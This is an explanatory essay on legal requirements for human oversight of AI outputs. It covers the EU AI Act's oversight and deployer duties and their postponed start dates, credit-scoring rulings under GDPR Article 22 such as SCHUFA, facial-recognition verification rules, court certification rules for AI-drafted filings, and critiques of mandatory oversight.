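Most rules about AI outputs apply to the organisation that uses the system and to the staff who see the output first. Few cover what those staff must tell the next person. In the European Union, a credit score can already count as a decision in its own right if a lender relies on it heavily enough. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many systems, from December 2027 at the earliest.

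### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, while Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. Some duties fall on providers, which develop the systems, and others on deployers, which use them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

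Awareness is a modest goal, since trained flight crews and physicians still made mistakes when the system was wrong. The duty to help overseers interpret an output may be more useful if providers give them something they can check in seconds. But Article 14 leaves the choice of measures open and does not explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps to make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person.

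In the fictional hospital, the logs might preserve the score of 0.30, but they would not show how it became "pneumonia" in the handover note. Neither article requires the junior doctor to tell the consultant that an AI was involved. Article 26 probably would not require anyone to tell the patient either, because its duty to inform people covers only Annex III systems, and X-ray software normally falls under Annex I.

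### When the duties begin

The oversight and deployer duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
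| Annex I products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

New copies of an older model also count as older systems. If a provider sold one copy of a recruitment tool before December 2027, a private company could buy another in 2029 without taking on the new duties, as long as the design had not changed significantly.

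A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems. Since February 2025, organisations have had to take measures on AI literacy, meaning their staff's ability to use AI knowledgeably. The 2026 regulation changed the duty from ensuring literacy to supporting its development. Organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

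The word "separately" suggests that a joint signature is not enough, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. The experiments on double checks showed that people may check less carefully if they can see an earlier verdict or know that someone else is also responsible.

Both verifiers could also follow the rule perfectly and still make the same mistake about the same face, because the software selects people who look alike. Suppose each verifier would wrongly confirm 60% of false matches. If their errors were unrelated, 36% of false matches would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 48% would, which is not much better than the 60% for one verifier.

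EU or national law can set aside the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Police and court rules for a single hand-off

When police use facial recognition on recorded footage, Article 26 forbids them from making a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output". A little extra evidence could satisfy this rule. The Detroit detective who sought Robert Williams's arrest had a facial-recognition lead and a contractor's choice from a photo lineup, so under it he could have argued that he did not rely solely on the software.

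Detroit's 2024 settlement deals with this problem more directly by banning arrests based solely on such a lineup, which looks like independent evidence but is not.

Article 26 also requires police to document each such search in the case file. A similar rule in Louisiana might have made it harder to describe a software match as advice from a "credible source". But the article provides only for regulators to see the record on request, and does not require police to show it to the judge who signs a warrant.

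Court rules require the lawyer who submits a filing to check its citations. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, also began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

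This check is better designed than a general instruction to be careful, because a database can quickly show whether a case exists. It also stops people from asking the AI to confirm its own citation. But these rules apply to lawyers, so they would not have covered the judges' staff behind the two faulty federal orders of 2025.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law focuses on whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company might therefore try to avoid this prohibition by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it.

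The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but refused to disclose how it had weighted the factors used to calculate it. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Such scoring is therefore lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

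The judges wanted to close a gap between the two organisations, a legal example of uncertainty absorption. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally lacked the information.

However, a high refusal rate does not prove that a bank relies strongly on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts. The score may have changed only five outcomes. Another bank with the same refusal rate might have refused only 40 without the score. A court that looked only at the refusal rate could not tell these banks apart.

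### How much reliance is enough?

When the SCHUFA case returned to the German court in Wiesbaden, the lender, TeamBank, said the score was only one factor among many. The court still found TeamBank's reliance on the score sufficient, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. TeamBank used a scoring model designed for its own loans and requested a score for every application.

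The applicant's score was 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The court required SCHUFA to explain this classification and rank the factors that had influenced the score. Someone who saw only the percentage could easily have thought the score was good, and the label alone did not show how large the risk was.

In another case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the CJEU confirmed its SCHUFA ruling even though the phone company might seem to be the ultimate decision-maker. The explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

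Courts disagree about how to establish that a company relied on a score. *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a ruling by the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, presumes that a company paying for scores relies on them heavily, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Another German ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), holds that an abstract possibility of influence is not enough to show reliance.

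Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), is similarly strict. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal to let customers pay later. The higher court overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that any decision had been made about this man. Without such a decision, he had no right to an explanation of the scoring. Customers will find this standard hard to meet, since they may know that a shop refused them credit but not what part a score played. The Bayreuth presumption puts the burden of showing this on those who have the information.

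A ruling that a score is a decision does not necessarily mean a person must be involved. In a 2025 case described in datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's application and rejected it about a minute later, with no human involvement. The data protection authority barred the credit agency from scoring this customer for automated decisions without consent. But it accepted the supplier's automated process as necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for failing to explain the process properly.

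### Authority to overrule an AI

Austria's public employment service won a case about its algorithm in 2025 by pointing to the role of the advisers who used it. The software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into high, medium and low groups, which affected the support they could get. Advisers interviewed each jobseeker and made the final assignment.

The data protection authority had banned the system in 2020. It cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The Federal Administrative Court was not persuaded, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The court noted that the service had trained the advisers, told them to correct the score when they disagreed with it, and monitored whether they did. It found "no indications" that they would treat the score as decisive.

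The judges had some grounds for this. Like the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, the advisers had information that the software lacked, such as a jobseeker's debts or housing problems. But instructions and permission to overrule a score do not show that people overrule it when it is wrong. A better test would have been to give advisers deliberately wrong scores and measure the share they corrected. The service is unlikely to run that test now. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete the system's data after the ban and has abandoned the project.

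Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than EU law does, although it keeps tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. An organisation that exaggerates its staff's role in a decision could deprive people of these protections.

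Clicking to approve is not enough to make a person's involvement "meaningful". But a court that looked at the effort and explanations of the analysts in Anthropic's trial would probably have found their involvement meaningful, even though the agent had steered most of their choices.

It is also unclear how these tests apply to a longer chain. In the credit cases, the score went directly to the company that used it. The hospital consultant never saw a score and made a real medical judgement based on a colleague's note. A court could call that meaningful human involvement, even though the software's output had largely determined the treatment.

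### Does mandatory oversight protect people?

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. In his view, the policies can also do harm, because an agency can use the presence of an overseer to justify a flawed system and then blame the overseer when it fails.

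Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted the system.

The Austrian jobseeker case illustrates part of Green's concern. The court decided whether advisers had enough control without having to decide whether the scores were good. But oversight sometimes works, as Allegheny's screeners and the Swedish radiologists showed. Green's demand for evidence about each kind of oversight is easier to defend than a general conclusion that people cannot oversee these systems.

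Defenders of mandatory oversight reply that a named person has to answer for the decision and can reverse it on appeal, even if that person is not good at spotting an AI's mistakes unaided. Someone who reviews a complaint hears from the person affected, and so has information the first overseer may have lacked.

That argument is stronger for appeals than for routine approval. An overseer with hundreds of cases and no time to examine them may only be there to take the blame, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support could help, if regulators interpret "support" to include enough time.

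Appeals also help only people who know that something went wrong. A rejected borrower has a reason to ask for an explanation, but a patient whose handover note wrongly reads "chest clear" receives no refusal that would prompt an appeal. A right of appeal therefore can't replace testing whether the first reviewer would catch such errors.
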